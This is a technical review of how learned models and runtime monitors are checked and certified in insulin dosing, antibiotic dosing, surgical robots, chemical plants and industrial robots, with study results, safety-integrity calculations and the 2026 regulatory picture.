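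In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan proposed learning a neural model from a patient's records and using it to choose insulin doses in real time. Because people take insulin in response to something, such as a meal or high blood sugar, a model trained on these records can confuse the effect of the insulin with the effect of whatever prompted the dose.

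Kushner and colleagues describe the most common pattern, in which a person takes a large bolus of insulin before a meal, the meal raises glucose, and the insulin lowers it only an hour or two later. Meal records are often missing or unreliable, so the network's data show a large dose followed by a rise. Automated pumps create a similar pattern because they deliver more insulin when glucose is already climbing. In both cases the insulin predicts a rise that it did not cause. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) also warns that models fitted only to data can mistake such correlations for effects of insulin.

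Such a model can forecast well as long as people keep dosing as they did in the records. It becomes dangerous when a controller uses it to choose the dose. If glucose is low and the model predicts that insulin will raise it, the controller will give more insulin.

### Checking the direction for every input

Kushner and colleagues tested whether small networks had wrongly learned that extra insulin raises glucose. Each network took the last 30 minutes of glucose and insulin readings and predicted glucose an hour ahead. To verify a network, they gave two identical copies the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. An optimisation program then searched for the largest amount by which the second prediction could exceed the first. If that maximum is zero or less, extra insulin at that time never raises the prediction.

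They compared three networks trained on records from a clinical trial.

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Can extra insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 mg/dL | Yes |
| Separate first layers for glucose and insulin | 47 mg/dL | Yes |
| Separate layers with restricted weights | 46 mg/dL | No, verified |

In one violation, based on a real glucose trace, the person's latest reading was a dangerously low 43 mg/dL. Raising an earlier dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units increased the second network's prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL. All three networks had similar average errors, so comparing those errors would not have revealed the problem.

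The researchers had already excluded periods with a recorded meal between the inputs and the predicted reading, but this evidently did not eliminate the violations. Unrecorded meals probably explain some of those that remained. The third network passed because its restricted weights allow insulin only to lower the prediction. This guarantees the direction of the effect but does not ensure that its size is accurate.

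Bagheri and colleagues later checked a wider set of physiological rules on a network trained on simulated patients. For example, the rules limited how fast glucose could change and required a large meal to raise it. The network's typical error was only 3 mg/dL, but it broke every rule they first checked. It satisfied some rules after they narrowed the input ranges, and a larger network satisfied a different set. One proof for the larger network took 16 days, so engineers could not repeat it each time a patient's model changed.

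### The PMB-NN study

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, combine a neural network with a short physiological equation. They used six to eight weeks of pump and sensor records from each of 25 people, and trained a separate model for each person. The equation is

dG/dt = −k(G − G_b) − S·IOB + c·COB.

G is glucose, G_b is the level it tends to return to, and k is how fast it returns. IOB and COB are the insulin and carbohydrate still active, and S and c are the strengths of their effects. Training penalises the network for forecasts that miss the measured glucose and for forecasts that deviate from the equation. The network alone produces the final forecast, so that forecast can still violate the equation.

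Zhang and colleagues changed one input at a time and checked the direction of the response in four tests. The percentages are medians for the largest change tested.

- **More active insulin** should not raise the forecast. The model passed in 57 per cent of cases.
- **More active carbohydrate** should not lower it. The model passed in 56 per cent.
- **A correction bolus when glucose is at least 180 mg/dL** should not raise the forecast. The model passed in 85 per cent.
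- **Rescue carbohydrate when glucose is at most 80 mg/dL** should not lower it. The model passed in 100 per cent.

The first two results are barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network may learn little from the running totals of insulin and carbohydrate because the recent glucose curve already gives it much of the same information.

The competing models differ most clearly on the correction-bolus test. The errors below are median absolute errors for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, measured in periods with and without basal insulin records.

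| Model | Error with basal records (mg/dL) | Error without them (mg/dL) | Correction-bolus test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMB-NN | 16.2 | 15.4 | 85% |
| Same network without the equation | 16.2 | 16.7 | 71% |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 15.8 | 17.3 | 11% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 17.5 | 18.9 | 1% |
| Transformer | 16.0 | 18.7 | 41% |
| Equation alone | 18.9 | 16.6 | 100% |

With basal records, the GRU had the lowest error, but it usually predicted that a correction bolus would raise glucose. The equation always predicts the right direction because its signs are fixed, but PMB-NN was more accurate at every horizon. PMB-NN's error grew to about 25 mg/dL at one hour and 30 to 32 mg/dL at two hours, when unforeseeable meals and doses matter more.

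Adding physiology did not always reduce accuracy. Without basal records, PMB-NN was more accurate than every competitor at 30 and 60 minutes. But accuracy and agreement with physiology did conflict during training. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes to the network's weights that would reduce each penalty pointed in nearly opposite directions, with median values of −0.90 and −0.83 on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite. They also tried a version that fitted the equation directly to measured glucose and put less emphasis on agreement between the equation and the network. When basal records were available, this version predicted high glucose more accurately, but it passed fewer direction tests in three settings.

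The network's forecast responds too weakly to insulin, which is a bigger concern than the pass rates suggest. Adding 2 units of active insulin lowered the one-hour forecast by a median of only 0.36 mg/dL, while the equation itself gives a fall of about 6 mg/dL with the study's median parameters. A controller that relied on the network would keep adding insulin to reach its target. A direction test would not detect the problem because the forecast moves in the correct direction, but an insulin-on-board cap would limit the damage.

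A monitor could run the correction-bolus test before each dose. If the median pass rate held in use, this would block about one correction in seven. The test covers only high glucose, but Kushner and colleagues' most alarming example occurred at a low reading. The tests also don't show how a person's glucose would respond, because Zhang and colleagues changed a model's inputs and did not give anyone insulin. Their participants were mostly older people using one type of pump and sensor system.

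Other groups have built physiology into recurrent networks. In *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling*, De Carli, Licini and colleagues (2025) used such a network to predict glucose in ten simulated adults whose insulin sensitivity varied over the day. Its predictions were more accurate than a linear model's.

### One calibration for many patients

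The same insulin dose affects people differently, and its effect on one person changes with illness, exercise and the time of day. A monitoring threshold calibrated on a whole population gives the right error rate on average, but the rate may be much higher for some patients. Calibrating on each person avoids this problem but takes time.

Zhang and colleagues measured how the error in 30-minute glucose predictions changed with the amount of personal data. With one day of data, the median error was 27 mg/dL, and the middle half of participants ranged from 19 to 38. With about three weeks of data, the median fell to 16 and the range narrowed to 14 to 18. A single error bar for all new users would therefore be far too narrow for some and needlessly wide for others.

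Setting an alarm threshold may take longer still. Readings from the same day reflect the same meals, activity and sleep, so a cautious engineer would count each day as one calibration case. Conformal prediction then needs at least 19 days to support a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per day, and 99 days for 1 per cent. The person's physiology may change before the calibration is finished. Participants' rankings by strength of insulin response correlated at only 0.38 between two recording periods, compared with 0.68 for rankings by the level to which glucose returns. The missing basal records in the earlier period may explain part of the difference, but the low correlation is still a reason not to treat a fitted insulin response as a fixed property of a patient.

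One compromise is to start each user with cautious limits based on population data and relax them as the user's own data accumulate. The cautious limits would cause more alarms in the first weeks, when the user is also learning how much to trust the device.

### A proof about drug concentration

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, prove a safety limit for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to treat the infection. The network is a controller, and a standard equation predicts the drug's concentration. After an oral dose D, the concentration at time t is

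C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume through which it spreads. The concentration rises to a peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. If c is the current concentration and f(c) is the dose the network chooses, the network must satisfy

c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe.

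For a patient with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, a dose raises the concentration by at most 0.77·D/V. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the current level is 12, the network can give at most about 517 mg.

Marabou, a neural network verifier, checks this condition for every input in the permitted range. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then confirms that the condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses. The proof relies on doses being at least t* apart. Each earlier dose has then passed its peak when the next one arrives, so the total concentration can rise only by what the new dose adds.

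The result covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and start at or below the concentration limit. The Rocq argument applies to any valid values of kₐ, kₑ and V, but Marabou has to check the network for each patient's own values.

The proof depends on several assumptions about the patient and the tools.

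- The body behaves like a single well-mixed container. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin use several.
- The patient takes the drug by mouth. For severe infections, doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- The patient's constants are correct and do not change. If the kidneys weakened and kₑ fell by half, the 517 mg dose in the example would take the concentration to 20.8 mg per litre, slightly over the limit.
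- The measured concentration is accurate.
- Marabou's answer is correct. Rocq accepts it as an axiom and does not recheck it.

The theorem rules out overdoses but not undertreatment, so a network that gave almost no drug could satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 synthetic patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. Their inequality could still be useful without a verified network, because a pump could use it to compute the largest permitted dose each time and reduce any larger request to that amount.

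### Detecting failures in surgical robots

Equations like these are not available for a needle slipping in a gripper or tissue stretching under tension. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, instead use a learned world model in their monitor, FoMo-FD. They trained robots on human demonstrations of four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube) with a real da Vinci research robot.

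The monitor learns the range of latent states that normally follow four recent camera frames and the next four commands. Its world model predicts by turning random noise into a latent state. To score an observed state, the monitor runs this process backwards to recover the noise that would have produced it. If that noise is unusually far from the centre of its distribution, the observed state was unlikely under normal operation.

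Huang and colleagues set each alarm threshold from 19 successful runs per task, the minimum for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. They then tested the alarms on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The 20 failure modes included dropped needles, misaligned rings, simulated blood on the lens, frozen cameras and commands the robot carried out wrongly. Three scores from the same world model gave very different results when the camera was on the robot's wrist.

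| Score | Failures detected | False alarms per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Backward score (FoMo-FD) | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |

The poor result for uncertainty contrasts with that of Ward and colleagues, whose uncertainty signal caught about 95 per cent of failures on a two-armed robot. The comparison is not an exact replication, because Huang and colleagues adapted the signal to measure the spread among 16 sampled predictions, while Ward's model predicts its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to uncertainty depending only on the forecast, not the outcome, and to prediction error penalising normal variation around a single forecast. The commands also helped, since a version without them detected 83.4 per cent.

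The headline detection rate is probably higher than the monitor would achieve in service. The monitor caught 98.7 per cent of the 230 failures that Huang and colleagues caused deliberately, but 87.8 per cent of the 90 that occurred naturally. It raised two false alarms in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 9 per cent. Training the model four times with different random seeds gave an average detection rate of 93.4 per cent and an average false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent.

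Camera position mattered even more. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, FoMo-FD detected only 46.2 per cent of failures. Surgeons usually work through an endoscope, whose view may differ from both cameras' views, so the wrist-camera result may not hold in an operating theatre.

FoMo-FD raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. An instrument moving at 1 cm per second would travel about a centimetre in that time, which is a long way near a blood vessel. For an unusual starting position, the delay averaged 3.4 seconds. FoMo-FD does not choose a recovery action once it has raised the alarm.

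No patients took part, and the real-robot tests used synthetic tissue. One operator provided all the demonstrations. Living tissue bleeds, moves as the patient breathes and differs between patients, so new calibration runs would have to cover that variation before the 5 per cent target could apply to surgery.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices and surgical robots before they go on sale. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment automatically, including insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. This final guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow FDA's quality-system regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026.

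In the guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe how the response to treatment varies between patients and within one patient, under normal and worst-case clinical conditions. Manufacturers should also describe every fallback mode and explain how the user will know which mode is active. FDA recommends recording how people in clinical studies respond when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode. Their response matters with insulin because a person may have to eat something within minutes of the alarm.

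The guidance recommends following IEC 60601-1-10 (2020 edition), an international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method during design. Under the standard, manufacturers specify how the whole system should respond, including how quickly it should settle and how far it may overshoot its target. They also analyse disturbances, such as meals or other drugs. A learned glucose model would have to meet those specifications for the full range of intended patients.

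The guidance asks manufacturers that use machine learning to describe the model, its training and how well the training data represent the intended patients. It also advises them to discuss their test plans with the agency early, but it is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning.

Under a 2022 US law, FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make after approval and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers a product's whole life, including performance monitoring after release. For a glucose model, a credible change plan would require the manufacturer to repeat the direction tests after each retraining, check the size of the insulin response and recalibrate every alarm threshold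 that uses the forecast.

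## Industrial plants and robots

Unlike an insulin pump, many chemical plants can reach a safe state by closing a few valves. They also change slowly enough for an optimiser to plan minutes ahead, using learned predictions of temperatures, pressures and flows that can later be checked against sensor readings. In factories and warehouses, learned models predict the effects of a robot's movements. A mistake can injure someone within a second, and there may be no sensor for what matters most, such as whether the gripper is holding the part.

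### Learned models in running plants

Google's data-centre cooling is a clear example of a learned predictor used to control a large plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different cooling settings. The system then chooses the settings that minimise predicted energy use while satisfying its safety constraints. The data centres used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling at launch than before AI control, and about 30 per cent less nine months later.

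The system discards any action in which it has low confidence. It then checks the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the local controller checks it again against its own list. If the system still violates a constraint, it automatically switches to a neutral state. Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. The local check matters most when a prediction is wrong, because it does not depend on the networks' confidence. Gamble and Gao do not report how often each check stopped an action.

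Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live tests at two other facilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of limit in those tests. A controller can guarantee that a command, such as a water-temperature setting, stays within range, but it can only predict whether a future sensor reading will. A bad model can therefore lead it to break a limit on sensor readings even if the software contains no errors. Some bad models would fail a direction-of-effect check, such as the rule in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) that more coolant flow or more heat should never reduce the predicted cooling power.

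The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller in a simulator built from plant data, and operators entered its recommendations by hand for six months. In early 2022 the controller ran the valves by itself for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that the plant had formally adopted it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems and uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

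Fixed rules limit the controller's commands, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stay active. Operators can also switch the controller off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. A monitor that treated every surprising action as an error would have interrupted a run that produced no substandard product.

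Aramco uses the same type of controller to remove acid gas at its Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas. The accounts of both plants describe learned control with conventional safeguards. Neither describes a world model that keeps making predictions during operation, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring one.

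Fusion researchers plan with learned models of the plant. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to predict how plasma behaves as a tokamak reduces its current at the end of a pulse. This phase is hard to simulate and can push the plasma towards instability. Ramp-downs planned with the model significantly improved the plasma's current and energy at termination. In one test, the researchers made their prediction in advance and then took a small step outside familiar conditions by raising the current 20 per cent above the baseline. The plan still ended the pulse successfully.

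*High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 25 networks to simulate another tokamak, DIII-D. The spread among their predictions could serve as a warning, although no real plasma is at risk in a simulation.

### Layers of protection

Process engineers assume that any control can fail, so they use several independent protections. In a tank, the basic control system adjusts the inlet valve to hold the level. If the level gets too high, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If it keeps rising, a safety instrumented system, with its own sensor, logic and valve, shuts off the inflow. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. An overflow pipe or a wall around the tank limits the damage if the trip fails.

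A learned optimiser normally belongs to basic control. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Suppose the control system overfills a tank once in ten years, operators miss one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in 50. The tank then overflows

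0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year,

or once in 5,000 years. If a poor world model led the optimiser to overfill the tank once a month, the tank would overflow about once in 42 years. The calculation also assumes that no common cause disables several layers together.

Trips protect only against breaches of limits that engineers chose in advance. IETF's *OT Actuation Finality* (2026), a draft on authorising commands to industrial equipment, points out that most harmful commands never reach a trip limit. An optimiser could ruin a batch or wear out a pump while every reading stays in range, so a monitor that compares predictions with measurements is still useful.

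### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail, using safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed at most once a year, each level limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
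|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Operators miss one alarm in ten, so the monthly overfills in the tank example would require the trip to act 1.2 times a year. That rate would put the trip in the last column, so a bad optimiser can change the standard of proof for the safety system behind it.

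SIL 1 looks achievable for a learned monitor when the safety function is rarely needed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 in 10, the monitor must detect 29 independent hazards without a miss. But the limit applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. If the sensor and valve together fail one time in 20, the monitor can also fail at most one time in 20, and the test needs 59 hazards without a miss.

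A robot working among people may need its monitor every hour. Engineers need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would take 100 robots four months of continuous work. Four years at the Yokkaichi plant come to about 35,000 hours, which would support a bound of only about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour even if no dangerous failure occurred.

For the rating, IEC 61508 requires not only test results but also evidence against systematic faults, which are design mistakes that recur whenever the same conditions do. For ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and review that code. A neural network has no line of code that implements "detect a dropped part", so they would need another argument that the network has learned the right rule. They would also have to show that the test hazards resemble those in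 service, that the monitor does not miss the same hazards as the planner, and that the evidence still applies after retraining.

False trips matter too, because restarting a plant can be expensive and sometimes hazardous. A check every five minutes with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would trip the plant needlessly about three times a day.

### A monitored inspection robot

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* tests a monitor on reading gauges with a robot's camera, a task from real plants. A successful run centres the gauge and gets an accurate reading. A known failure, such as a partly hidden needle, gives a wrong reading that could conceal a dangerous pressure. A run with glare, shadow or blur counts as unfamiliar and gives no reading.

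The researchers trained one world model on 14 videos of successes and another on 14 videos of failures. Each model predicts the latent state of the next frame, and its score for a video is its largest prediction error. The researchers used conformal prediction on separate videos to set a threshold for each model. A video looks like a success if its score exceeds only the failure model's threshold, and like a known failure if it exceeds only the success model's threshold. If a video exceeds both thresholds, it is unfamiliar.

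| True class | Test videos | Correct at the 90% threshold | Correct at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 91% | 76% |
| Known failure | 37 | 92% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar | 53 | 91% | 77% |

Raising the thresholds made all three results worse. The rule gives no label to a video that stays below both thresholds, so higher thresholds probably left more videos unlabelled. The study compared seven scores at three thresholds on these test videos, so the best combination would probably do worse on new ones. All the footage came from one office and one industrial site in a single month.

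The monitor gave the wrong label to three of the 37 known failures, or 8 per cent. That is below the 1-in-10 limit for SIL 1, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 20 per cent. Some of the three may also have received the "unfamiliar" label, which would still have prompted a response. A safety rating for the monitor was not an aim of the study.

The monitor's responses suit gauge reading well. In a demonstration on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, the robot zoomed in and tried again when a reading was blurred, and noted known failures so that it could return to those gauges later. In the recorded videos, the monitor reached its decision about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer. On the robot, however, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay is usually acceptable for reading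 a gauge, but not when a person is in the robot's path.

Factory robots that act on a world model's predictions have less operating history than learned controllers in plants. In their September 2026 survey of world models for robots, Wang and colleagues still list calibrated uncertainty, latency, verification and recovery as open challenges.

### The rules in late 2026

IEC 61508 predates modern neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, explains how the standard's principles might apply to them. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI that can only influence one indirectly, and AI isolated well enough that it can't affect one. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. The report contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

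The main standard for robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition has one part for manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots in a workplace. Its safety functions usually have a performance level from a to e, a scale defined in ISO 13849-1. Levels b and c correspond to SIL 1. Many robot safety functions need level d, which corresponds to SIL 2. Demonstrating level d by operation alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

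Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that ISO 10218 mainly suits robot arms bolted to the floor. Mobile robots have a separate US series, R15.08. Its second part requires a risk assessment of each site before installation, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. The third part, which covers users' duties in daily operation, completed the series in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

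The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" and relies on machine learning. A monitor that kept learning in service would clearly qualify if it performed a safety function. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a network with fixed weights. A learned optimiser outside the safety function is not covered by this requirement.

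The EU's AI Act originally classed AI in machinery as high-risk if it served as a safety component and the machine needed outside assessment. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment made that month delays the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also appears to leave requirements for AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers should confirm which law applies before planning around either date.

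### Should a learned monitor count as protection?

Many safety engineers want AI kept out of the safety function. An article in EHS Today argues that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, and that a 3,000-pound vehicle must stop even when its navigation system has misread the scene. A separate system with defined, verifiable logic should therefore stop the vehicle, according to the article. ENEOS followed the same principle in its plant. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

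Companies that sell AI for robots see a larger role for it. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety systems are inadequate for robots that work outside cages in unstructured spaces. In June 2026 it launched Halos for Robotics, which Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era* (2026) presents as a route to certifiable applications. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics describes work on making AI responsible for virtual fences that a robot cannot cross. He says progress is slow because safety engineering is deterministic and AI is probabilistic.

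Fixed rules miss hazards that nobody listed. In 2018 a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. An EHS Today article attributes the accident to a safety system that did not account for what the robot was carrying, and recommends better site assessments. A learned monitor might have recognised the leak, but only if its sensors could detect it and its training had covered something similar.

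Much of the dispute over whether a learned monitor needs a SIL depends on what its output can change. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026) describes a warehouse robot that shares its workspace with people and travels at up to 2 m/s. If the monitor can only slow or stop the robot, a missed hazard makes the robot no less safe, because the certified stopping system still works. The monitor then needs no SIL, although unnecessary stops may cause other problems. If the operator raises the speed limit because the monitor reports an empty aisle, a missed person could be killed, so the monitor needs a rating. Current evidence supports using a monitor to slow or stop the robot, but no published work on world models comes close to supporting its use to raise the speed limit.

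### Stopping halfway through a task

A robot may also have to stop when no monitor has found anything wrong, for example because a supervisor cancels the job or a work permit expires. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised, and that stopping partway through can create risks of its own. Engineers therefore need to approve in advance how the robot will exit each stage of a task, such as carrying parts across a walkway.

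| Stage when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Approaching the part, gripper open | Stop in place |
| Holding the part above the walkway | Move to the nearest stand and put it down |
| Pressing the part into a fixture | Release the pressure, then withdraw |

The first exit is the simplest, for the same reason that ContactGuard cancels a grasp before contact.

Some machines already have suitable states. PackML, a common scheme for controlling packaging machines, has separate commands to hold, suspend and resume work. The OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* makes these commands available to other systems. For glass-processing machines, the OPC Foundation specifies that a user must interrupt a running job before the control system can withdraw its release. This gives the machine time to reach a defined state, but it would be too slow if a person were in danger.

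Delays can also let a robot act after its permission has ended. The IETF draft lists the case of a permit that expires while a command is waiting in a queue, so the system should check permission again just before the motor moves. If a withdrawal of permission takes half a second to arrive, a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers another metre in that time.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. The number of trials needed depends on the length of the shortest dangerous stage. If that stage takes up 2 per cent of the cycle, 100 random withdrawals have a 13 per cent chance of missing it entirely, and 149 are needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Engineers can save time by also testing each stage deliberately.

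The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes two ways to recover a robot cell after an error. Either an operator confirms that the problem is solved and the robot continues, or the whole cell resets and restarts its cycle. Continuing is faster, but the world model's latent state may still represent a part that someone removed during the stop. The robot should therefore take new observations and discard its old rollout before it moves.
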